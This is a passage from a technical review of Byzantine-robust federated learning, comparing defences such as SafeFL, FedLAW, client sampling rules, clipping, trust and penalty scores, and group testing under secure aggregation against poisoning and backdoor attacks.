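Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, consider it unrealistic to expect a server to hold data that matches the clients' data. In their method, SafeFL, the server generates a dataset from the history of the global model. The examples only need to give benign and malicious models different losses, and do not need to look like real data.

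During the first 25 to 30 rounds, the server groups the clients' models with K-means, averages the largest cluster and stores each resulting global model. It then starts with 100 artificial examples and repeats three steps thousands of times.

1. It picks a stored model at random, along with the model from 15 rounds later.
2. It trains the earlier model on the artificial examples for 15 steps.
3. It measures the squared distance between the result and the later model, and adjusts the examples and their labels to reduce that distance.

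Training a model on the finished examples moves it along roughly the same path as training on the clients' real data did. From then on, the server computes the loss of each client's model on these examples. One variant, SafeFL-CL, clusters the losses and averages the models in the largest cluster. The other, SafeFL-ML, rejects every client whose loss is above the median and gives the remaining clients more weight the lower their loss.

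Dou and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 30 of them malicious. Across six attacks, including backdoors and mixtures of backdoor and untargeted attacks, SafeFL-CL classified 95% to 100% of the clients correctly. FLTrust, which compares client updates with one that the server computes on real trusted data, classified 70% to 88% correctly. The final SafeFL-CL models reached 79% to 83% accuracy, compared with 84% without an attack.

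The paper reports that SafeFL-ML classifies 89% to 95% of clients correctly, which its median rule as described cannot achieve. The rule rejects about 50 of 100 clients, so with 30 attackers it rejects at least about 20 benign clients and can classify at most about 80% correctly.

The server must still trust the clients when it uses synthetic data, since the data comes entirely from their models. The early rounds still depend on a benign majority that forms the largest cluster. If attackers control that cluster, they determine the stored path, and models that follow it will score better on the synthetic data.

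Detection also depends on the clustering method. When Dou and colleagues switched to DBSCAN for grouping the losses, detection under one untargeted attack fell from 100% to 70%. Storing the history takes up to 22.4 GB, and the stored models may reveal information about clients' data. Clients can add noise to protect their data, but the highest noise level the paper discusses lowered the accuracy of plain averaging from 85% to 70% even without attackers.

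### Learning the weights from reported losses

Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, let clients compute the losses on their own data. Their method, FedLAW, treats the weight of each client in the average as something to learn along with the model. It looks for the model θ and the weights w_1 to w_n that minimise

w_1 × f_1(θ) + … + w_n × f_n(θ)

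where f_i is the loss on client i's data. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. No weight may exceed a cap t, and at most s weights may be non-zero.

With t = 1/(n − f) and s = n − f, this becomes subset selection. The weights must add up to 1 and none can exceed 1/(n − f), so at least n − f of them must be non-zero. Since at most s = n − f can be non-zero, each of those weights must equal the cap, and the server averages exactly n − f updates with equal weight. A looser cap permits unequal weights. With 100 clients and t = 0.02, for example, the server could spread the weight over as few as 50 clients.

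The score of a group also changes. FedLAW looks for the group whose members have the lowest average loss after the model takes a step along their own average gradient. For a small step size α, this is roughly

average loss of S − α × ‖average gradient of S‖²

The second term favours groups whose gradients point the same way, but also groups with long gradients. The proofs therefore assume that no malicious gradient is longer than the longest benign one, a condition the server can approximate by clipping.

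If each client's loss in the seven-client example is half the squared distance between the model and that client's point, a group's score after a full step is half its variance. FedLAW's objective therefore picks the same group as the smallest-variance rule.

### FedLAW's alternating steps

FedLAW does not search through the groups. It alternates between the model and the weights, and each round takes two exchanges with the clients.

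1. The server sends out the model, and each client returns its gradient g_i.
2. The server takes a trial step with the current weights and sends out the trial model. Each client returns its loss l_i and its gradient at the trial model.
3. The server gives each client a score, in which β is a step size and G is the weighted average of the gradients at the trial model:

   h_i = w_i + αβ × (inner product of g_i and G) − β × l_i

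4. It keeps the s clients with the highest scores, sets the other weights to zero and adjusts the remaining weights to the nearest values that satisfy the constraints.
5. It repeats the model step from the original model with the new weights.

A client gets a high score if its gradient agrees with the group's and its loss is low. With the subset-selection settings, step 4 selects the n − f clients with the highest scores, which takes almost no time.

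Parsa and colleagues prove that the weights settle down and that the model approaches a neighbourhood of a good solution rather than the solution itself. The size of that neighbourhood depends on how far the weighted average can be from the true benign gradient. If H² bounds the variance of the benign clients' expected gradients, their bound on this distance is at least

(2√f + 2f/√(n − f)) × H

For 100 clients and five attackers, the squared bound is about 30 H². The exact smallest-variance rule has a proven coefficient of 0.23 in the same setting, so the theorem gives little information about FedLAW's accuracy. The proofs also fix t and s at the subset-selection values, so they do not cover the unequal weights among benign clients, which the paper credits for part of FedLAW's advantage.

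Another problem with the convergence proof is that it requires β to shrink towards zero. A selected client starts the next round with a score of 1/(n − f) plus a term proportional to β, while a rejected client has only the second term. Once β is small enough, the selection can no longer change, so a malicious client that behaves well until then stays selected whatever it sends afterwards.

The FedLAW experiments used 200 clients, of which 10% to 40% were malicious. At 40%, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under label flipping, 8.3 percentage points above the best baseline. When attackers reversed their gradients and the data was more uneven, its lead was 3.1 points. The baselines included Krum, several median-type rules and bucketing, but not MeanwO, CAF or nearest-neighbour mixing.

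### What happens when clients lie about their loss

A malicious client can raise its score by reporting a falsely low loss. In the near case of the seven-client example, with truthful losses, the five benign clients have a total loss of 4.0 after their own step. The group of B, D, E, F and G has 4.6, so FedLAW's objective is lower for the benign group. If F and G report a loss of zero, their group's total drops to 2.64 and FedLAW selects both attackers, for an error of 1.6. Without clipping, lying also lets them move further out before FedLAW excludes one of them, which raises the largest error they can cause together from 1.51 to 1.95.

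A separate theorem by Parsa and colleagues covers false losses, provided they are not negative. It adds the following term under the square root in the error bound, where m is the benign clients' average loss:

2f² × m / (α × (n − f))

A client can understate its loss the most early in training, when losses are high. The server must also reject negative loss values, because a sufficiently negative one would guarantee the client's selection.

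As a further defence, FedLAW discards clients whose reported losses are unusually low. This can catch clients that greatly understate their loss, but a benign client with easy data may also report a low loss. Attackers who understate their loss only slightly can gain aggregation weight for a few rounds. In the paper's test of such an attack, the malicious clients' weights still fell to nearly zero, but took longer to do so.

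Parsa and colleagues argue that attackers whose gradients agree with the benign ones are too weak to matter. Their test of the ALIE attack, which uses small coordinated shifts, supports this, since even plain averaging did fairly well. In the ProDiGy experiments, however, the same attack left plain averaging close to random guessing on very uneven data.

### Letting clients vote

Voting requires clients to send less information than reporting a loss value. In the two-phase scheme of Yi and colleagues, the server first prepares the two opposite candidates mentioned earlier. The inner candidate averages a tight group of updates found by CenterwO or MeanwO, and the outer candidate averages the updates that remain after the most central ones are removed. Each client then tests both models on its own data and votes for the one with the lower loss, and the majority vote determines which model is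 chosen.

In a FEMNIST test with 14 of 35 clients malicious, the best of the older rules fell to 20% accuracy under its worst attack, compared with 62% for the voting scheme. The result is from 2023, so it does not show how voting compares with ProDiGy, CAF and the other methods from 2025 onwards.

Attackers also vote, so the benign clients have to be nearly unanimous. With 35 clients, a candidate needs 18 votes to win. If all 14 attackers vote for the worse candidate, at least 18 of the 21 benign clients have to vote for the better one.

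The earlier example with 11 updates and one parameter shows how a vote can fail. The candidates are 0.67 and −0.67. In the sneak case, the benign average is −0.57, so −0.67 is the better choice. The two benign clients at −5 vote for it, but the two at 3 and the four attackers vote for 0.67. The three benign clients at 0 are indifferent, and even if they all vote for −0.67, it loses by six votes to five.

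The vote fails because each client at −5 has only one vote, even though these clients have far more to lose than the others. A hospital with rare patients is in the same position. Reported losses would show how much each client stands to lose, but attackers could exaggerate theirs.

### When most clients are malicious

If attackers are a majority and the server has no trusted data, no method can guarantee a single good model. Suppose a quarter of the clients are benign. The attackers can split into three groups of that size, each following the protocol on its own invented data. The server then sees four equally plausible groups, and the best model may be different for each.

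List-decodable learning handles this by keeping a list of models. In this example, the list needs at least four, one for each population. In general, if the benign share is γ, the list needs at least 1/γ models, rounded down.

*LiD-FL* (2025) applies this idea to federated learning. It guarantees, under assumptions on the loss function, that at least one model on the server's list performs well, even without a benign majority. The guarantee does not identify that model, and the others may be useless or controlled by the attackers.

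A server with a few trusted examples can choose from the list of candidate models by picking the one with the lowest loss on those examples, which requires far less data than training does. A vote would not help, because the attackers would outvote the benign clients. Without trusted data, each benign client can test every candidate on its own examples and use the one that works best for it, but the clients may then end up with different models.

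## Sampling clients and keeping track of them as membership changes

In a large system, the server samples only some of the clients each round, so attackers can by chance form a majority in a round even when they are a minority of all registered clients. Clients also join, leave and return, so the server has to decide how much weight to give their past behaviour.

### Attackers in a random sample

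Suppose N clients are registered, M of them are malicious, and the server draws n at random. The number of attackers in the round follows the hypergeometric distribution:

chance of exactly i attackers = C(M, i) × C(N − M, n − i) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. If the server in the seven-client example sampled three clients, it could draw 35 groups. Five of them contain both F and G, so the attackers would have a majority in one round out of seven on average.

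When N is much larger than n, only the malicious share M/N matters. With a share of 20%, a round of 10 clients has two attackers on average, but at least half of the clients are malicious in 3.3% of rounds. No aggregation rule can bound the error in such a round. The chance of at least one in 100 rounds is

1 − (1 − 0.0328)^100 ≈ 96%

Larger samples reduce the risk quickly.

| Clients per round | Rounds with at least half malicious | At least one such round in 100 | At least one in 1,000 |
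|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3% | 96% | almost certain |
| 20 | 0.26% | 23% | 93% |
| 30 | 0.023% | 2.3% | 21% |
| 50 | 0.0002% | 0.02% | 0.2% |

When 10 clients are sampled, the chance of a round without a benign majority depends strongly on the malicious share. It is 0.16% when 10% of clients are malicious and 15% when 30% are. Population size matters less. At a 20% malicious share, the chance falls from 3.3% in a large population to 2.5% with only 100 registered clients. With 100 clients, a sample of 41 or more always has a benign majority because only 20 clients are malicious.

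Even with a benign majority, robust aggregation can fail if the server prepares for too few attackers. If 20% of all clients are attackers, a sample of 10 contains more than two of them in 32% of rounds, so the average is a poor choice for f, the number of attackers the server prepares for. With a sample of 50, the server has to prepare for 21 attackers, rather than the average of 10, to keep the risk of exceeding f in any of 100 rounds to about 1%. Overestimating f weakens the guarantee, so the robustness coefficient κ in an average round cannot be below 1.11, compared with 0.33 if the server knew that there were 10 attackers.

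### How many clients to sample

In their 2024 paper on client sampling, Allouah and colleagues turned this calculation into a rule for choosing n. If the server wants a benign majority in all T rounds and accepts a risk r of failing, it is enough to sample

n = ln(4T/r) / D + 2, where D = ½ × ln(1/(4q(1 − q)))

and q is the malicious share, with the first term rounded up. For 100 rounds, a 1% risk and 20% malicious clients, the rule gives 50 clients. It is cautious, since in a large population 31 clients already keep the risk below 1%. Because the number of rounds appears only inside a logarithm, training ten times as long needs only ten more clients per round. The malicious share has a much larger effect. The rule gives 124 clients at 30% and 522 at 40%.

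Allouah and colleagues also proved that the rule is close to the best possible. If the sample is smaller than the rule's sample size by more than a constant factor, the server will fail more often than planned, whatever limit it sets on the number of attackers.

Sampling more clients than the minimum lets the server prepare for a smaller share of attackers, because the share in each round varies less. This lowers the error that remains after long training, but only up to a second threshold:

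n = max(1/(½ − q)², 3/q) × ln(4T/r) + 2

For 500 rounds, a 1% risk and 20% malicious clients, the first threshold is 57 sampled clients and the second is 186. Above the second threshold, the share of malicious clients the server prepares for is within a constant factor of the true share, so sampling more clients reduces the lasting error by at most a constant factor. Without attackers, the main error term keeps shrinking as the sample grows.

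In experiments with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious, training on handwritten characters for 500 rounds failed whenever the server sampled fewer than 30 clients, about half the number the rule requires. With 15 malicious clients, the rule set the sample size at 26, and the server guarded against 11 malicious clients although the sample contained only 2.6 on average.

Sampling also weakens client momentum, since a client that takes part only a few times has few past gradients to average. Allouah and colleagues point out that several local training steps can partly compensate, because an update that combines many gradients is less noisy. When they raised local steps from 5 to 35, accuracy under the stronger attacks improved.

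### Rounds that are too small

The sampling rule assumes that the server gets all n clients it asked for. But phones lose their connection and satellites pass out of range, so the size of a round varies too. In *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, Maric and Abbas (2026) studied 200 clients, 15% of them malicious, each taking part independently with a fixed probability. When that probability was 2%, a typical round had about four clients, and attackers made up at least a third of the participants in more than 21% of rounds.

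The risk does not rise steadily as rounds get smaller. With four participants, it takes at least two attackers to make up a third of the round, which happens in 11% of rounds. With three, it takes at least one, which happens in 39%. With one participant, the risk equals the share of clients that are malicious, 15%.

A round of four clients is also too small for Krum's condition, n ≥ 2f + 3, with even one attacker.

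Maric and Abbas simulated 300 rounds of sign flipping against the coordinate-wise median. The squared error of the model's parameters fell below 0.001 when 30% of clients took part in each round, but stayed at around 0.01 when 3% did.

Attackers can make this worse by choosing when to appear. If each attacker takes part with probability a and each benign client with probability b, the expected numbers give

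malicious share of the round ≈ M × a / (M × a + (N − M) × b)

If 170 benign clients each take part in 3% of rounds, about five are present in a round on average. If all 30 attackers take part, they make up 85% of the round. Attackers need to take part in only 17% of rounds to make up half of the participants on average.

Random selection protects the server only if the server selects from all registered clients and the selected clients respond. If it selects only from clients that report being available, an attacker's clients can always report that they are and so be selected more often. Maric and Abbas suggest limiting the weight of clients that take part much more often than benign ones should. However, a benign hospital server that is always online would also look suspicious next to a phone that connects only at night.

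### Responding to an unlucky round

The server can see how many clients are in a round but not how many of them are malicious. If a round is too small, the server can skip the update or wait for more clients. Maric and Abbas tested both options with a minimum of eight clients and 3% participation. Skipping removed the error spikes but slowed training, since only about a quarter of the rounds had eight or more participants. Keeping the updates from small rounds until eight had accumulated gave similar protection, and training started about as fast as without a minimum.

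Eight clients is still a small sample. If 15% of clients are malicious, about 2% of eight-client rounds contain at least four attackers. Attackers can also help a round meet the minimum. If three benign clients are online and five attackers join them, the server accepts a round that is 63% malicious. If the server stores updates between rounds, it should count each client only once, or a few attackers could fill the store.

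The server can instead trim more updates when a round is small. This helps when there are more attackers than expected but they are still a minority. Once they make up half the round, no amount of trimming is safe, and the server can only limit how far any one round can move the model.

### Clipping the change between rounds

*Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues, 2023) proposes a limit on client updates that works with any aggregation rule. The server stores the direction g in which it last moved the model. It subtracts g from each new update, shortens any difference longer than λ, aggregates the differences with a robust rule and adds the result to g.

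new g = old g + aggregate of clip(x_i − old g)

In the seven-client example, suppose g is the benign average, (1, 1), and only E, F and G take part. If F and G both send (1000, 1), the coordinate-wise median of the three updates is (1000, 1). With λ = 0.5, the server shortens the attackers' differences from g to 0.5, and the output is (1.5, 1). The attackers still determine the output, but the shortening reduces the error from 999 to 0.5.

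Clipping also distorts benign updates. If C takes part, its update differs from g by 1.41, and the server shortens that difference to 0.5 as well. Malinovsky and colleagues avoid most of this distortion in Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, the version they analyse.

1. Each client computes its gradient at the current model and at the previous one, using the same examples, and sends the difference.
2. The server shortens every difference longer than λ = 2L × (length of the last model step), where L bounds how fast the gradients change as the model moves.
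3. It combines the shortened differences with a robust rule and adds the result to g.
4. With a small probability p, the server instead asks a larger group for full gradients and computes g afresh.

A benign difference is at most L times the length of the last step, so the limit leaves it unchanged unless the clients also compress their messages. The limit shrinks as training converges and the model's steps get shorter. If a round includes only attackers, they can change g by at most about λ, but the error stays in g until it is next computed from scratch.

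The larger group must have a benign majority. With 20 attackers among 100 clients, a group of 50 is large enough, since attackers can make up at most 40% of it.

After K rounds, the expected squared length of the benign gradient is at most

2Φ / (γ(K + 1)) + 4D × G² / p

where γ is the step size, Φ measures how far training starts from its goal, G² again bounds the spread of the benign gradients, and D grows with the assumed malicious share. The first term shrinks with more rounds and the second does not.

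Frequent bad rounds also force the server to take shorter steps. The proof requires the step size γ to be at most 1/(L(1 + √A)), where A contains a term of about 80 × (chance of a bad round)/p² for ordinary aggregation rules. If 3.3% of rounds are bad and p = 0.1, this term alone limits γ to about 1/(17L). At that step size, one bad round can change the next step by at most about 12% of the previous step's length.

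Allouah and colleagues object that the lasting error is 1/p times as large as it needs to be. To keep computation no higher than in ordinary training, p must be about one divided by the number of examples per client. With 500 examples per client, the error is therefore about 500 times as large as necessary.

Malinovsky and colleagues tested clipping against an attack in which malicious clients behave normally until they have a majority, then send the vector that returns the model to its starting point. The server sampled four clients per round from 15 benign and 5 malicious ones, all with the same data. Attackers have a strict majority in only 3.2% of these rounds, but without clipping the model never got away from its starting point. With clipping, it converged to the exact solution. In tests on handwritten digits with uneven data, no robust rule withstood this attack without clipping. Those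 tests used clipping together with client momentum, and this combination has no convergence proof.

### Reusing the updates of absent clients

The server can also avoid malicious majorities by storing the latest momentum vector from each registered client and applying the robust rule to all N vectors in every round. Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025) describe this method, DeMoA, in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*. If only E, F and G take part in the seven-client example, the server combines their new vectors with the stored ones from A to D. The attackers then supply two vectors out of seven instead of two out of three.

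If s is the probability that the server samples a client, the stored vectors change as follows:

sampled client: m = (1 − αs) × m + α × (new gradient)

absent client: m = (1 − αs) × m

Shrinking the absent clients' vectors too adds less noise than the simpler rule of shrinking a vector by 1 − α only when its client takes part. Both rules give the same vector on average, but under the simpler one the shrinking depends on the random draw, which adds noise in proportion to the squared length of the stored vector.

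Otsuka and colleagues prove that the lasting error does not grow when fewer clients take part, unlike the 1/p term in the clipping bound. But when participation is low, their theorem allows a malicious share of only about 1 in 600, for an aggregation rule with a constant of 10 (their example value) and α near 1. They call this limit mild because it does not tend to zero as participation does. Their experiments used a malicious share of 20%, far above the limit.

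In those experiments, a server trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, five of them malicious, and sampled each client with a probability of 10%. Methods that applied centred clipping only to the sampled clients collapsed in the first epoch, when most of the sampled clients were malicious. DeMoA trained stably and had the highest final accuracy in most settings. A momentum version of Byz-VR-MARINA-PP also did not collapse, but it was less accurate. It did worst when there were no attackers, which Otsuka and colleagues attribute to the bias from clipping. DeMoA performed poorly with some other aggregation rules.

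The method requires the same clients to participate repeatedly. The theorem assumes that every client takes part in the first round, and the server has to store a full-sized vector for each client. For the 1,663,370-parameter image network, that is about 6.7 MB per client, or 6.7 GB for 1,000 clients and 6.7 TB for a million. An attacker's last vector also keeps its influence while the attacker is absent. Otsuka and colleagues did not test attacks designed to exploit this.

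### Checking a client against its own past

Stored updates can also serve as evidence about a client. FLDetector, which Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, introduced, predicts what each client should send next. As Dou and colleagues describe the idea, benign clients follow the training algorithm on their own data, while attackers craft models that are inconsistent from round to round. In terms of gradients, the prediction is

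predicted gradient = client's previous gradient + H × (change in the global model)

where H estimates how the gradient changes as the model moves. The server measures the distance between the prediction and what the client sends, and averages it over recent rounds to get a suspicion score. *FedSECA* (2024), which uses FLDetector as a baseline, sets the window to ten rounds. A statistical test, the gap statistic, then estimates how many clusters the scores form. If there is more than one, the server splits the clients into two clusters with K-means and keeps the one with the lower scores.

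The check can catch attackers whose updates are hidden among benign ones. In the inside case of the seven-client example, suppose each client's loss is half the squared distance from the model to its point. The model starts at (0, 0), and the server moves it to the plain average, (1.43, 1). Every benign gradient then changes by (1.43, 1), as predicted. If F sends the same update as before, its unchanged gradient differs from the prediction by 1.74.

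F can pass the check perfectly by following the protocol on an invented data point at (2.5, 1), which does the same harm in the first round. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (Palit, 2025) also cites PoisonedFL, an attack in which malicious clients evade defences by keeping their updates consistent across rounds.

FLDetector needs a previous update from the same client to predict its next one. The prediction becomes less reliable the longer the client is absent, because the Hessian estimate H has to account for a larger change in the model.

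### Averaging each client's contribution

Otmani, El-Azouzi and Labatut (2025), in *FedSV*, score clients by their Shapley value, which is the average change in the model's quality when the client joins a group of others. The server measures quality on its own test data. An exact calculation for 20 clients would need more than a million groups, so it samples random orders in which clients could join. It pairs each order with its reverse, since errors in the two tend to cancel. The server then updates a running value for each client:

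running value = α × (previous running value) + β × (new Shapley value)

FedSV sorts the running values and finds the best cut into two clusters. If splitting reduces the total squared distance within clusters by at least a set amount λ, the server averages only the cluster with the higher values. Otherwise, it keeps all clients. In the experiments λ was 0, and splitting never increases this distance, so the published version always drops the lower cluster, even when nobody attacks.

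Otmani and colleagues tested FedSV on handwritten digits with 20 clients, each holding three of the ten digits. Under sign flipping, its accuracy stayed close to that of training without an attack even when half the clients were malicious, and its loss still behaved like the attack-free baseline's at 55%. Multi-Krum failed at 50% even when the server knew the exact number of attackers.

The comparison also showed that filtering can exclude rare data. Multi-Krum, configured for 50% malicious clients, did worse when 20% of clients were malicious than when 40% were. In the 20% case, the attackers held half of the examples of digits 0, 1 and 2. Multi-Krum never selected the benign clients with those digits, because their models were far from the others.

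FedSV can resist a malicious majority because the server has its own test data, so the experiments do not show how much the running average adds. They also do not test clients that are often absent, because all 20 clients took part in every round.

### Penalty points

DROP, by Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *DROP*, gives each client a penalty score that starts at zero. In each round, the server divides the models into two clusters by repeatedly merging those that increase the variance within clusters the least. It treats the smaller cluster as suspicious and updates the scores:

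suspicious client: score = score + penalty

other client: score = the larger of 0 and (score − reward)

The server leaves out clients whose score has reached a threshold, even if the clustering accepts them, and may ban repeat offenders permanently. When attackers are the majority in a round, the clustering marks the benign clients as suspicious. If the attackers' scores have already reached the threshold in earlier rounds, the server rejects both groups and in effect skips the round. Otherwise, it accepts the attackers and penalises the benign clients.

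Syros and colleagues motivate the scores with an example in which 40 of 100 clients are malicious and the server samples 20 clients per round. They estimate that attackers outnumber benign clients in about a third of rounds. The hypergeometric formula gives 10%, which is still often enough to ruin a training run.

After averaging the remaining clients, DROP trains a cleaned copy of the model on artificial examples, so that hidden backdoors do not carry over. Generating these examples requires a small set of clean data. In ten CIFAR-10 training configurations, where backdoors succeeded 86% to 97% of the time without a defence, DROP reduced the average success rate to 1.93%. Syros and colleagues also tested seven existing defences, and none gave consistent protection in all ten configurations.

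This result gives little evidence about the penalty scores, because only 10 of the 50 clients were malicious and 25 took part in each round, so attackers could never make up more than 40% of a round. Syros and colleagues also say that a lighter version, which keeps the clustering and the scores but has no cleaned copy, may not stop stealthy backdoors.

### Trust scores with a learned policy

Palit lets a neural network decide how to change each client's trust. Every client starts with a trust of 1, and the server multiplies its weight in the average by its current trust. After each round, the basic update is

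new trust = trust × (1 − λ × anomaly + η × contribution)

Here λ and η are fixed constants. The anomaly score combines the direction of the client's update, its length compared with the median, and its effect on accuracy on the server's validation data. The server also keeps a running estimate of the probability that each client is malicious. The network raises, lowers or holds each client's trust based on these signals. It learns by trial and error from a reward. The reward increases with accuracy and correctly penalised attackers, and decreases with wrongly penalised benign clients and successful attacks. Training therefore needs a simulation in which the true attackers are known.

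Palit tested this on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, 20% of them malicious, and half taking part in each of 50 rounds. The network reached 61% accuracy, while random choices and two simpler learning methods stayed at about 16%. But the backdoor worked 41% of the time, against 36% under random choices. The trust scores barely separated attackers from benign clients, with an AUC of 0.53, where guessing gives 0.5. With very uneven data, the backdoor success rate rose to 61%. The experiments did not include Krum, the trimmed mean or any other standard robust rule, so they show only that this policy learns better than the other learned ones.

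### Newcomers and late attackers

A record of past behaviour is useful only if clients return. If a service samples 100 of its million phones in each round, the average phone takes part 0.1 times in 1,000 rounds. Even in the thousandth round, about 90% of the participants are there for the first time. By contrast, if 20 hospitals all take part in every round, each soon has a long record.

| Method | A newcomer's record | One attack after nine clean rounds |
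|---|---|---|
| FLDetector | no prediction in the first round | a deviation ten times the usual one raises a ten-round average by a factor of 1.9 |
| FedSV | an initial value set by the server | the new round has a weight of β = 0.7 in the running value |
| DROP | a score of 0, the same as a client that was never flagged | the score rises at once, but only if the clustering flags the client |
| Palit's trust scores | full trust | trust falls in proportion to the anomaly score |

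Scoring clients over a long history reduces false alarms, but it also makes it harder to catch a client that turns malicious after behaving well. In FLDetector, for example, the average over past rounds hides such a client's first attacks. DROP avoids this by not letting scores fall below zero, so clients cannot build up credit to offset later attacks. FedSV gives the latest round a weight of 0.7, so it reacts quickly, but one unlucky estimate can exclude a benign client.

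An attacker can also rotate identities. Suppose the penalty in DROP is 3 points and the reward is 1. An identity that the server catches once needs three clean rounds to return to zero. An attacker with 40 identities could attack with 10 of them in each round while the other 30 lower their scores, and no score would rise above 3. No other scoring rule avoids this problem, because the limit in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* applies to malicious clients that can change every round.

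Clipping the change between rounds depends less on client identities, because the server stores only one direction for the whole system. This method still needs a benign majority in the larger rounds, when the server recomputes that direction from scratch.

### Fresh identities

An attacker does not need rotation if it can create new identities freely. Suppose Palit's server has halved an attacker's trust in each of three rounds, leaving it at 0.125. Registering again restores full trust, which multiplies the attacker's weight by eight. New identities also raise the malicious share in the sampling formula. If 200 of 1,000 clients are malicious and the attacker adds 200 more, that share rises from 20% to 33%, and the chance that at least half of a 10-client round is malicious rises from 3.3% to 21%.

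*Integrating Identity-Based Identification against Adaptive Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Szeląg, Chin and colleagues, 2025) tested attackers that reconnect after the server removes them. Twenty clients trained a small network for 50 rounds to predict diabetes from survey answers. The attackers first sent random noise, which Krum or the trimmed mean detected. After the server disconnected them, they reconnected and used the subtler ALIE attack. Final accuracy on this two-class task was 50.5% with Krum and 58.1% with the trimmed mean.

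The defence gives each client a secret key tied to its identity. When a client connects, the server sends a random challenge, and only the holder of the key can compute the right response. The server refuses identities it has already removed. With this check, final accuracy was 74.0% using Krum and 74.6% using the trimmed mean.

The check proves that a client holds the key for an identity, but not that its operator has only one identity. In the demonstration, the client sent its own identity string, and the server issued a key for it. The experiment therefore shows the value of keeping banned clients out, assuming they cannot register under another name. Szeląg and colleagues expect this assumption to hold mainly in settings such as cloud systems, where identities are harder to replace. A consortium of hospitals can also check its members by contract, whereas an open app needs another way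 to make new accounts hard to create.

A permanent ban makes any detection error permanent. If the server wrongly flags the only hospital that treats a rare disease, the ban excludes those patients' data from all later training.

A server could instead give newcomers little weight and raise it as they build a record. Attackers can prepare for this by registering identities early and behaving well until their weight is high enough. Honest newcomers would also have little influence at first. In the service with a million phones, where most participants are new in every round, nearly all clients would stay at the starting weight, so the scores would hardly change the average.

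## Selecting clients when the server sees only group sums

The selection methods described so far need to see each client's update. Some systems hide individual updates because an update can reveal the data behind it. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, recovered 94% to 100% of the images in batches of up to 128 from a single gradient, without tampering with the model. The attack needs a network whose first layer connects every input to every neuron. If only one image activates a neuron, dividing the neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives that image exactly. The attacker then subtracts the image's contribution from the gradient, which often leaves another neuron with only one image, and repeats the process.

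### Masks that cancel in the sum

Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (So, Güler and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard protocol, in which every two clients agree on a secret random vector, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.

Suppose three clients want to send 2, 0 and 5. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 50, clients 1 and 3 share −20, and clients 2 and 3 share 70. The server receives

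client 1: 2 + 50 − 20 = 32

client 2: 0 − 50 + 70 = 20

client 3: 5 + 20 − 70 = −45

These numbers add up to 7, the correct sum, but each one alone looks random. If a client drops out, its masks no longer cancel. Clients therefore split their mask seeds into shares and give these to one another, so that the server can rebuild that client's masks.

The masks also hide attackers. In the near case of the seven-client example, the server would learn only that the updates add up to (13, 7). Seven benign clients that each sent about (1.86, 1) would produce the same sum. The server can no longer compute the distances between updates, which Krum and the other distance-based rules need.

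Cryptographic protocols can give the server some of the information that group sums hide. Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2025), in *FedGT*, describe a protocol that reveals only the pairwise distances between client updates, so that the server can run Multi-Krum. They note that the distances may leak further information and that each client's communication grows with the number of clients. Another protocol, RFA, approximates the geometric median through repeated secure sums, but it cannot identify malicious clients.

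### Comparing the sums of small groups

A simpler compromise is to run secure aggregation within small groups and compare the group sums. *CQSA* (Nath and Kasyap, 2026) does this with a quantum version of secure aggregation. In each round, the server shuffles the clients, divides them into groups of four or five, and applies a rule such as Krum to the group sums.

A server that sees only group sums can reject a group but cannot tell which member caused the problem. One attacker also corrupts the whole group's sum, as in bucketing. If 10% of clients are malicious, about 59% of groups of five contain no attacker. If 20% are malicious, the share falls to about 33%, so most sums are poisoned and a rule that relies on a benign majority fails.

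### Group testing

If the groups overlap, the server can narrow suspicion down to individual clients. The idea comes from medical screening, where a laboratory tests a mixture of several people's samples and a negative result clears all of them. FedGT, by Xhemrishi and colleagues, applies this idea to federated learning.

1. The server assigns the n clients to m overlapping groups. An assignment matrix records the choice, with one row per group, one column per client, and a 1 wherever the client belongs to the group.
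2. Each group runs secure aggregation, so the server sees m sums.
3. The server tests each sum for signs of an attacker.
4. A decoder combines the test results and infers which clients are malicious.
5. The server removes these clients and trains with the rest under ordinary secure aggregation.

The server can use any test on the group sums to flag groups. The published test uses 100 labelled examples held by the server. For each group model, it measures accuracy on these examples and the model's position along the direction in which the groups' final layers vary most. K-means then clusters the groups on these two numbers, because groups with the same number of attackers tend to have similar values. The server treats the cluster with the highest average accuracy as clean and flags all other groups.

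The server always treats the best cluster as clean, so at least one group passes. If every group contains an attacker, the server still accepts the least damaged groups as clean.

### Five clients in two groups

Xhemrishi and colleagues illustrate the assignment matrix with five clients and two groups:

| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Client 4 | Client 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
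| Group 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose each client has a 20% chance of being malicious and each test has a 5% chance of being wrong, the error rate FedGT assumes. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that each client is malicious, given the test results.

| Group 1 | Group 2 | Attackers, if the tests are right | Client 2 | Clients 1 and 4 (each) | Clients 3 and 5 (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
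| clean | clean | none | 0.2% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| flagged | clean | 1, 4 or both | 4.8% | 49% | 2.5% |
| clean | flagged | 3, 5 or both | 4.8% | 2.5% | 49% |
| flagged | flagged | any of 25 combinations | 62% | 32% | 32% |

If both groups test positive, the tests are right, and there is exactly one attacker, the server can identify it as client 2, the only member of both groups. The server can never tell client 1 from client 4, because they belong to the same group and no other. With two attackers, the server can't be sure that client 2 is one of them, since clients 1 and 3 together would also make both groups test positive.

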